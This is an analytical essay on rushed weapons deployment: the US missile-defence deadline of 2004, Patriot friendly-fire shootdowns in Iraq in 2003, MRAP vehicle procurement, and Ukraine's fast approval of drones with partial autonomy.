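The first delivery date for this system, 2003, was set before the Rumsfeld Commission. Under President Bill Clinton's "3+3" plan of 1996, engineers would spend three years developing a national missile defence. If the government then decided to build it, they would have three more years to field it. After failures in this and related programmes, Pentagon officials asked Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, to lead a review. Cerniello (1998) reports in *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems* that Welch's 16-member panel found a "rush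 to failure" and thought the plan was highly unlikely to succeed on schedule.

The panel argued that hurrying had delayed the weapons. Officials who felt the need was urgent had accepted fewer tests and less preparation on the ground. The flight tests then failed, and the programmes fell behind while engineers worked out why. The panel wrote that in its experience "high technical risk is not likely to accelerate fielded capability" and is much more likely to cause delays, higher costs and outright failure.

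THAAD, an interceptor meant to protect troops from shorter-range missiles, was their clearest example. Its managers had planned 20 flight tests in two years, then cut them to 13 to avoid delaying deployment further. By early 1998 it had missed its target in all four attempts, and it soon missed again. According to Peters, people blamed many of its problems on the compressed schedule.

Welch's panel also thought officials misunderstood the purpose of developmental tests, which was to find faults. Officials were treating one hit as grounds for a major decision, such as whether to buy operational missiles, according to the extracts in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Missile Defence Comment and Developments* (1998). The panel wanted more ground testing and more time between flights to correct what had gone wrong. It did not think extra money alone would help much.

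Others at the Pentagon shared some of these worries. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon test office, warned that a 2003 deployment would squeeze 10 or 12 years of work into six. The programme planned 16 flight tests by the end of 2003, compared with 111 for Safeguard, the missile defence that the United States briefly operated in the 1970s.

Supporters of missile defence rejected the panel's diagnosis. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring (1998) argued in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure* that a real and urgent threat was driving the schedule. He and others blamed the slow progress on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. Republican defence experts in Congress said the panel had failed to appreciate that an urgent need justified unconventional methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense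 Program*.

The complaint about urgency is hard to reconcile with Welch's own record. The commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) lists Welch as one of the nine members who signed the unanimous warning that July. He evidently took the threat seriously and still thought that rushing the programme would delay a defence against it. Hamre told senators in 1998 that release from the treaty would do little to speed up the work. The United States withdrew in June 2002, and the interceptor failed that December because of a separation problem that had no obvious connection to the treaty.

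Welch's panel did get the programme more time. In January 1999 Defense Secretary William Cohen moved the deployment goal from 2003 to 2005, and the Pentagon spread decisions over several years instead of making them all in 2000. But the Pentagon also told managers to do nothing that would rule out an emergency deployment in 2003. When the panel reviewed the programme again in 1999, it warned that this instruction could lead managers to put preparing for early deployment ahead of finishing development.

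Delays were already using up the extra time, and the programme had no spare kill vehicles. When a motion sensor failed in the vehicle for the next test, engineers took a replacement from the one meant for the test after that. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2000 Welch's panel thought the programme was on track technically but still called the 2005 date "high risk".

### Where the 2004 date came from

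In 1999, Congress passed a law committing the United States to deploy a national missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible", but it didn't name a year, which left the timing open to argument. Bush's order replaced this condition with a date. In the White House's *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities* (2002), he described the first capabilities as "modest" and planned to begin operating them in 2004 and 2005. They would include interceptors on land and at sea, and more of the shorter-range Patriot missiles.

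The Pentagon planned to have ten ground-based interceptors in place in 2004, six at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Ten more would follow at Fort Greely in 2005. Boese's *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* gives September 2004 as the date for the first elements.

North Korea had recently acknowledged a nuclear weapons effort, and reporters asked whether this explained the timing. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), Bush's press secretary said it did not. He said the possible threat from hostile states had shaped the overall policy, but technology and successful tests had determined when to act. The claim was odd because a test had failed six days earlier. The Arms Control Association wrote that the people working on the system least expected an order to bring deployment forward.

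Critics suspected that Bush wanted the shield in place for the 2004 election. During the campaign, Bush promised that officials would declare the system operational by the end of December 2004, according to AFP's *Rumsfeld says missile shield will soon have 'modest capability'* (2004). The promise suggests that the date was politically useful, but it doesn't show that the election was the reason for it. The public record shows that officials in Washington set 2004 as a delivery date, and that no intelligence estimate had identified it as the year when the danger would come.

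### The request to skip the testing law

Fielding the shield in 2004 conflicted with the federal law on operational testing, because the ground-based interceptor had not yet undergone any. In February 2003 Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, revealed that the administration's budget contained a provision to exempt the interceptor from that law. Schrader (2003), in *Missile Defense Waiver Sought*, reported that this would have been the first formal exemption for a major weapons system.

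At a Senate hearing on 18 March, Pentagon officials told Levin that they had never meant to avoid operational testing. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, called the provision "a funding issue, not an operational issue", according to the Acronym Institute. He said it was meant to let the agency spend its money on every part of the deployment, including tests. Levin replied that the wording would still exempt the system from such testing, and the officials agreed to change it.

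The officials, however, had not agreed to test first. Boese reports in *Pentagon, Levin Dispute Missile Defense Success, Testing* that they said operational testing would have to wait until the system's parts were in place. They were right that nobody could test the whole system before building it, because the interceptors depended on radars and command links spread across thousands of miles. But the agency could still have tested single interceptors against targets during construction, as it had been doing since 1999.

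Early in 2003 Thomas Christie, the director of the Pentagon's test office, wrote that the ground-based defence "has yet to demonstrate significant operational capability", according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Systems Not Ready for Action, Pentagon Says*. At the March hearing he said that Fort Greely "may have some capability" against a real attack, depending on whether intelligence gave warning and sensors were in the right places.

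### The tests that did not happen

The agency made its eight intercept attempts between October 1999 and December 2002 and hit the target in five. Kadish admitted that these tests were "very scripted". Engineers had programmed the kill vehicle with information about the target in advance, and the first plan for each interception relied on tracking a beacon on the target. Hits under these conditions are weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform against a missile launched without notice. Scripting is still a sensible way to begin, and Welch's panel had criticised the programme for planning to use decoys in its first attempt.

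The number of intercept tests planned before deployment kept shrinking. In January 2003 a defence official said that the agency might manage up to five more, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon to delay missile intercept testing until fall* (2003). The agency had just cancelled two tests, and it soon replaced a third with two booster flights without an interception. By April it had dropped another, scheduled for just before deployment. Government Executive's *Pentagon cancels three more missile defense tests* (2003) reported that two remained.

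The agency carried out neither before the end of 2004. After repeated postponements, it held its next test against a target on 15 December, this time aiming only to fly the kill vehicle close to the target. The test failed when the interceptor shut down. It was the first test in two years and the first to use the booster meant for the finished system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Defense System Fails Test*. A week later Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary again, told reporters that there were already "interceptors in the ground" and that the system would soon have a modest capability.

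The agency had found its existing booster unsatisfactory and needed to try out two possible replacements, which would have interrupted the intercept tests even without a deadline. But because of the deadline, the Pentagon did not wait for those tests. It put interceptors into silos before their booster had carried a kill vehicle to a single successful interception.

The agency kept testing less than it planned long after 2004. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, quotes a later finding by Congress's auditors that the agency had done so for a decade across its missile defence work, which left it with less data on what its weapons could do. The 2004 deadline can hardly explain all of the missed testing.

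### "Better than nothing"

On the day of Bush's order, Rumsfeld made the main case for fielding the system early. He said the United States had no defence against a long-range missile, and the first 20 interceptors would give it some ability to stop a small number of them, "which is better than nothing". In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Briefing Transcript* (2002), he was careful not to promise more, saying he wanted to put something in the ground, get used to it and improve it. He said the Polaris missile had failed repeatedly in its early tests, and American forces were using the Predator drone in Afghanistan before it had passed all its tests.

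The Predator comparison is limited because crews and engineers can learn from every mission a drone flies, while an interceptor sits in a silo. Its crew can rehearse and its technicians can learn to maintain it, but they can find out whether it hits a target only by firing it at one. The agency did not try that for two years after the order. Calling early fielding "better than nothing" also leaves out a drawback. The White House (2003) said there would be no "final, fixed missile defense architecture", so the design was likely to need changes after the first interceptors were in their silos.

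Rumsfeld had a stronger argument about the use of missiles as threats. At a 2001 hearing, in remarks published by AIP, he said that ballistic missiles "work without being fired" because they change how other governments behave. He argued that if Saddam Hussein had shown that he had a nuclear missile before invading Kuwait in 1990, European governments would not have joined the coalition against him. The 1999 intelligence estimate supports part of this. Analysts thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq would value long-range missiles more for deterrence and coercion than for fighting a war, and that even a few unreliable ones would be enough for those purposes. A shield that might stop one or two missiles would make such a threat less convincing. But the analysts also expected these countries to respond to American defences with more missiles and with devices to get past them.

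These arguments for an imperfect shield hold as long as the president knows how imperfect it is. At the March 2003 hearing, Senator Evan Bayh asked whether the Pentagon was advising the president that the system would have a 90% chance of stopping a North Korean nuclear missile aimed at Los Angeles or San Francisco. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, answered, "Yes, sir." Levin, who knew the classified figure, said he was surprised. Two days later, Aldridge explained that he had meant the chance of stopping a single missile by firing several interceptors at it.

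Aldridge's figure fits the test record if several interceptors are fired at each missile. If each interceptor hits five times in eight, two give an 86% chance of at least one hit and three give 95%. But with only eight attempts, five hits establish at 90% confidence only that an interceptor works at least 34% of the time. At that rate, it would take six of the first ten interceptors to reach a 90% chance of a hit. Even a large salvo could fail if all the interceptors shared a faulty part or a decoy fooled every kill vehicle. Welch's panel also pointed out in 1999 that the Pacific test range had only one launcher for these interceptors, so the Pentagon could not flight-test whether two of them would work together until it built a second.

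## Patriot missiles and the Iraq war of 2003

Three months after President Bush ordered the missile shield into service, American and allied troops invaded Iraq with a different missile defence, the Army's Patriot. Patriot's newest missile had gone through operational testing, unlike the shield's ground-based interceptor. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none did any damage. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Hurried preparations may have contributed to the first of these losses, but the main causes had existed for years before the war.

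### What a crew can see and stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station. When the radar detects an object, software uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends out a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. The crew then sees a symbol on a screen that shows how the software has classified the object.

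*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running a Patriot battery. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The crew can abort a missile in flight or put the launchers on standby so that nothing can fire, but they have few other ways to influence an automatic engagement. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the mode "mostly an all-or-none" feature.

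Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks so much automation made sense for a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where software can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but that the Army came out of the war trusting the system too much.

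### What the tests had found by 2003

The newest missile, PAC-3, destroys its target by hitting it, while the older PAC-2 explodes nearby. Boese (2002) reports in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* that PAC-3 missed only one of ten targets in developmental testing. Soldiers then ran four operational tests between February and May 2002, and something went wrong in every one. PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five targets. One missile missed, another hit its target without destroying it, and in each of the last three tests a missile failed to launch as planned. The failures had different causes, including a launcher that lost power and a bad cue from a ground computer.

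General Kadish, whose agency ran the programme, still wanted PAC-3 in the field as soon as possible. He said that the problems were "not severe", that engineers could fix them while production continued, and that American forces had nothing else as good.

The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) judged the testing adequate to assess the PAC-3 missile against a set of existing and expected threats. But according to its *Annual Report FY 2002*, the next flight test was not due until May 2003, five more were planned for the following fiscal year, and the 17 planned after that had no funding. Crews were supposed to fire two missiles in quick succession at each ballistic missile, but according to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*, PAC-3 had not shown that it could do this when it went to war.

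Late in 2002 the Pentagon decided to buy 208 more missiles over two years to meet "immediate inventory needs". FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin received an order for 88 missiles instead of the planned 72, that 12 more were expected, and that deliveries would speed up early in 2003. The increase came too late to make much difference in Iraq. Lockheed Martin had delivered around 50 missiles by the end of 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles* reported that just over 50 were available for the war.

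Crews fired four PAC-3s at two Iraqi missiles and destroyed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Operational tests had failed to demonstrate that the PAC-3 could do this. Older PAC-2s made most of the other intercepts.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

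The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The Patriot software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

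The aircraft's transponder had passed a check before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The board suspected a power failure that had triggered no warning in the cockpit. Planners had also set the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF, and the board thought the poor connection might have been one reason for this. Those codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. A fuller picture of the air traffic might still have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

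US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Associated Press reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt.

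By then, commanders had begun looking for a way to check targets before a battery fired. After the Tornado was lost, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. The air defence command centre accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other seem more credible. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

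Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know the mode or forgot it in the rush. Hawley also says that there was no incoming missile, only a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The PAC-3 flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft. If interference caused both batteries' reports, the second report should not have made anyone more confident that the missile was real.

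According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the inquiry also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The standby arrangement was meant to prevent another accident like the Tornado's. It had been in use for at most ten days when an order meant only to prepare the battery launched the missile that killed White. If commanders had switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode instead, that order alone would not have launched a missile, though a crew convinced that an enemy missile was coming might still have chosen to fire.

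### Mostly friendly skies

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army had claimed success in all nine in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to three weaknesses. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews had also learned to trust a largely automatic system and were running it in conditions that did not suit it. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, and Hawley agrees that people could be overwhelmed if they had to approve every shot. But in 30 days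 Iraq fired only nine missiles that needed stopping, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate system will make some bad mistakes. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. There were nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In the actual war, crews fired at 11 supposed missiles, two of which were friendly aircraft.

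No ordinary test could have measured a danger this rare. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Testers would need about 47,000 sorties without a shootdown to show, at 90% confidence, that the true rate was no higher than that. This figure comes from the formula used earlier for the imaginary drone. But testers didn't need to wait for a shootdown, because IFF failures were common enough to show up in exercises.

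### Tests nobody ran and warnings nobody acted on

The Army had neglected some important tests. The test office's 2004 entry on Patriot, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, explains that the Army had only one simulator suitable for the 2002 trials, so it could test only one battery at a time. These tests could not show how communication between two batteries and a command centre might lead to a mistake. The office now wanted more simulators, and exercises with many types of aircraft.

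But the Army already knew about much of what went wrong. The Defense Science Board wrote that the IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. Hawley says that incidents like those of 2003 had also occurred in operational tests after the 1991 war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automated air defence, and an Army investigator later told him it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. In the years between, the Army had put less experienced crews in charge of the system and given them less training.

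Patriot wasn't the only weapon with this problem. In its report for 2002, the test office described an error in how a glide bomb called the Joint Standoff Weapon estimated wind. Navy testers had recommended studying whether to correct the error, but nobody acted, and bombs missed their targets in Iraq in early 2001.

Hawley partly blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons. Officials fix the requirements early and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money to rethink it. Managers' concern with schedules can reduce the effect of test results even when no war is expected. The IFF problem also involved aircraft, ground batteries and the codes they shared, so fixing it may not have been any one manager's job.

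### How much was due to the schedule?

The United States chose when to invade Iraq, so it faced no threat date like the one in NSC 68. Preparations were still rushed, and the clearest effect of this on the shootdowns was probably that communications equipment had not arrived. Even this link is uncertain, because the British summary gives no reason for the delay.

If the invasion had come a year later, that equipment would almost certainly have arrived. The Army would also have had time for more PAC-3 flight tests, but the tests planned for that year were against ballistic and cruise missiles and would probably have revealed little about mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. The batteries would still have had the same automatic mode, and the Army would still have trained crews to trust it. The Army had failed to deal with these problems in the 11 years since Hawley's warning, so there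 is little reason to think it would have dealt with them in another year.

Training and automation therefore explain more of the two losses than the schedule does. Equipment faults also contributed, especially to the loss of the Tornado, which a working transponder would have prevented.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed its specific permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Patriot had stopped every missile it was supposed to, but the Army had left known problems unfixed and lost much of the use of the weapon in the middle of a war.

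The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft's IFF be checked after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted a fix for the encrypted IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software that gave Patriot operators more control. In two flight tests in 2004, the Army met the objectives left over from 2002.

The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they were truly proficient. Patriot was already supposed to be under "positive human control", but in his experience officials could treat "a warm body" at the controls as enough to meet that requirement. Directive 3000.09 would probably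 not have required senior officials to review Patriot either, because it exempts supervised defences against sudden attack. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

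## Weapons rushed during wars: armoured vehicles in Iraq and drones in Ukraine

The best evidence that rushing weapons into service can work comes from wars that had already started. In 2007 the Pentagon began sending thousands of blast-resistant trucks to Iraq before it had finished testing them. The trucks protected their crews well, although people still dispute how many lives they saved. Ukraine now approves more than two new drone systems a day and relies heavily on combat to show which ones work well. Commanders in both wars already knew what was killing their troops, so neither effort depended on a forecast.

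### Two years of delay, then a rush

In mid-2008 roadside bombs and similar devices caused about 75% of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, protects against them with heavy armour, a high floor and a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had known about the threat from mines and improvised bombs before the insurgency began in 2003 but had not acquired such vehicles.

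Marine commanders asked for 1,169 better-protected vehicles in February 2005, but the Marine Corps decided that armoured Humvees would be enough. According to *Tell-Tale MRAPS* (Lamb, 2017), Marine headquarters also stopped treating the request as urgent. Neither the Army nor the Marines asked for money for a large MRAP programme, while Congress was adding $200 billion a year to support the wars. The first MRAP contract came in November 2006, 21 months after the request.

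Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, learned about MRAP vehicles by chance from a newspaper. He later recalled that no senior civilian or military official supported a crash programme, but in May 2007 he made the vehicles the Pentagon's top-priority purchase.

### Why the vehicles came quickly

Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed the programme twice. Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress that MRAP differed from slower programmes mainly because existing technology could meet its requirements. The Pentagon set few requirements and did not insist on a single design. It hired nine companies and ordered at least four vehicles from each for the first blast and driving tests. One company could not deliver its test vehicles in time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. Five companies eventually received nearly all the orders.

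The vehicles arrived without radios, jammers or other mission equipment, which a Navy centre in South Carolina installed. According to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), the first ten vehicles waited an average of almost 14 days for this work, which then took another 14 days. A year later, the centre processed 276 vehicles in a week, and the wait and the work together averaged under ten days per vehicle.

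The Navy official who approved production told managers to go as fast as possible without skipping any required step, so they overlapped the steps, first testing whether the hull protected the crew. Factories had built 1,278 vehicles by the end of October 2007, the month operational testing began, and 9,946 by the end of June 2008, when it finished. This concurrency of testing and production worked because the early tests covered crew protection, the most important feature.

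Money and priority also helped. Congress paid for most of the vehicles through emergency war funding. Gates gave the programme a rating that put its orders ahead of other customers'. Some companies bought steel at their own risk before they had orders. Sullivan thought other programmes could copy the simple requirements and mature technology, but not the top priority or the nearly unlimited budget.

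Sullivan also credited the "very short and inflexible schedule" with keeping immature technology out. This is a good argument for a strict delivery date, since a company with an unfinished design had no chance of meeting it. But a strict date only helps when something already on the market will do the job. The officials who set the 2004 date for the American missile shield, for example, had no proven interceptor to buy.

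By July 2009 the companies had built 16,204 MRAPs, and total production funding was about $22.7 billion. When production ended in 2012, they had built nearly 28,000, of which 24,059 were sent to Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress had appropriated $47.4 billion (Parrish 2012, *Biden, Carter Applaud Team MRAP as Production Ends*). Hicks and Sherman, in *Move Fast and Scale*, cite the MRAP program as a precedent for the Replicator drone initiative but note that the program "did not integrate emerging technology".

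### Faults found in the field

Driving tests found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every company's vehicles. The Pentagon never fielded 110 vehicles it had ordered from two companies, because early testing found too many problems. The GAO warned that design changes might mean refitting thousands of vehicles already delivered. Mechanics had to maintain designs from five companies with few parts in common.

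The Pentagon's test office judged that all six main variants could protect their crews against the threats in the requirements. But its report, *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, rated two of them "not operationally suitable" because they were unreliable. One of the two was also hard to tow. The office accepted that the urgent need had forced the military to field the vehicles after "minimal testing", but noted that this left little opportunity to improve the design before troops used it.

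The weight and height that helped MRAPs survive bombs also made them prone to roll over. *Prevention of Injury in Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Accidents* (Pakulski, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 420 accidents between November 2007 and August 2009. Of these, 178 involved rollovers, which injured 215 people, and 16 involved power lines. In a separate set of 130 Army accidents, nine people died, all in rollovers, and five of them drowned after their vehicles went into water.

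MRAPs were tall and heavy, so longer testing could not have made them stable on collapsing roads, though it could have improved drivers' training sooner. A Marine Corps newsletter warned drivers of this danger in June 2008, according to CBS News, when thousands of MRAPs were already in use. The Pentagon later used what it had learned in Iraq when it bought a more mobile version for Afghanistan, and the GAO reported no major problems in that version's testing and early fielding.

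### How many lives the MRAPs saved

Officials cited by the Congressional Research Service (2009) said that 6% of troops in MRAPs became casualties, compared with 15% in Abrams tanks and 22% in armoured Humvees. The MRAP rate was almost three-quarters lower than the Humvee rate, but these figures do not adjust for the size of the bombs or for where and when each vehicle was used, and MRAPs arrived late in the Iraq war.

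*The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) is the main challenge to the official figures. The two economists compared monthly deaths in 424 Army units as their vehicles changed. Military secrecy rules made them disguise the vehicles' names, but they name the MRAP and the Humvee in a later article quoted by Breaking Defense (2012). They found that replacing light vehicles with armoured Humvees saved infantry soldiers' lives at a reasonable cost, but that replacing those Humvees, at $170,000 each, with MRAPs, at $600,000 each, did not appreciably reduce deaths.

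That finding is weaker evidence against the MRAP than it sounds. In one of the economists' preferred comparisons, replacing 100 light vehicles with armoured Humvees meant 0.36 fewer deaths a month in an infantry unit, and replacing them with MRAPs meant 0.31 fewer. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so either vehicle could have been much better than the other.

The MRAPs also came too late for the worst of the fighting. Army casualties peaked about four months before its first MRAPs arrived, and units with MRAPs had less than a quarter as many days with casualties as units with armoured Humvees. Rohlfs and Sullivan roughly estimated that, in a more typical period of the war, MRAPs for infantry would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well below the $7.5 million they treated as good value.

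Lamb objects that the economists' study counted deaths and ignored the wounded. The 2011 paper does include injuries, but its estimates for MRAPs vary too widely to support a conclusion. Overall, the evidence suggests that an MRAP was much safer than a Humvee when a bomb went off. It is less clear how many deaths the whole programme prevented, because many of the vehicles arrived when attacks were becoming rarer.

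The Pentagon lost far more time deciding to buy MRAPs than it could have saved by cutting tests. The developmental and operational tests took 16 months in all, and the first vehicles arrived about three months after the first contract. If the Marine Corps had signed that contract in February 2005, it could have finished every test before fielding any vehicles and still had MRAPs ready by late 2006. Instead, the first units received vehicles in October 2007 that were still undergoing tests. Factories would have needed time to expand whenever the contract was signed.

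### How Ukraine approves and revises its drones

In Ukraine, a weapon needs official approval, known as codification, before the state can supply it to its forces. Under the old rules, officials would not evaluate a product until a state customer had confirmed a need for it. *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* describes a reform that removed this condition. The manufacturer now approves its own technical specifications and takes full responsibility for them.

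Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same period of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). Nearly 91% were Ukrainian-made. The approved models include drones, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) covers separately.

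Approval lets a drone into the market but doesn't guarantee large orders. Most of the money goes to systems that have shown they work in combat, according to NACP's *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement following NAPC recommendations*, from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency. Units can also earn "e-points" for successful strikes and spend them on equipment. By December 2025 they had bought 160 ground robots this way, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*. In effect, front-line units do much of what operational testers do in peacetime, and a maker whose drone fails at the front has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

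Some of the approved drones can carry out part of an attack without a pilot. The UB60D is an FPV drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Its software locks on to a target and follows it, so the drone can finish its attack even if the radio link fails, according to *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. If the pilot has chosen that target, the American directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

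Ukrinform's *Ukrainian military approves Svitlovod FPV aerial system for service* describes a drone that detects and recognises targets automatically. An operator controls it through a fibre-optic cable, and automatic recognition does not mean the drone decides what to attack. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could help drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

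Jamming is a major reason for giving drones this software, but drones can also avoid it by trailing a fibre-optic cable. These drones have no radio signal to jam, and their pilots stay in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. So even under daily attack, Ukraine has not relied on autonomy alone to get past jamming.

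### Large numbers, but few hit rates

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported that Ukraine was building about 300 long-range drones a day by August and planned to reach 1,000. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed a record 33,000 Russian drones in March. Ukraine's defence ministry is also buying 8,000 Octopus interceptors, which guide themselves in the final stage of flight.

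These figures show the scale of the drone war but not how well the automatic guidance works. To judge that, researchers would need launch and hit counts for guided and unguided drones flown against similar targets under similar jamming. The closest figure to a success rate comes from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), which reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russian jet-powered drones by September. But that rate measures air defence, not how often a guided attack drone hits the target its pilot selected. Many of the other figures come from a government at war, which has good reasons to present its weapons favourably.

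### American drones and Russian jamming

The American company Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost drones, which look like small helicopters and do reconnaissance, early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people who said the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. Another source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could throw a drone off its flight plan.

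Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first. It said its staff worked with users every day and sent software updates in real time. In December 2023, 22 months into the war, it delivered an updated model, the Ghost X. The company says this model proved that engineers had addressed the earlier problems. Ukraine's military would not discuss how well Anduril's equipment performed, so outsiders must rely largely on the company's account.

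Later crashes had other or undisclosed causes. During an American exercise in Germany in early 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers because of a rotor fault, which Anduril says it fixed. In November 2025, two of the company's Altius drones, which can carry weapons, crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. Anduril had already sent hundreds of Altius drones to Ukraine, where its founder said they had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company called the failures isolated and said the model had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not find out how many other test flights had failed, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from these two crashes.

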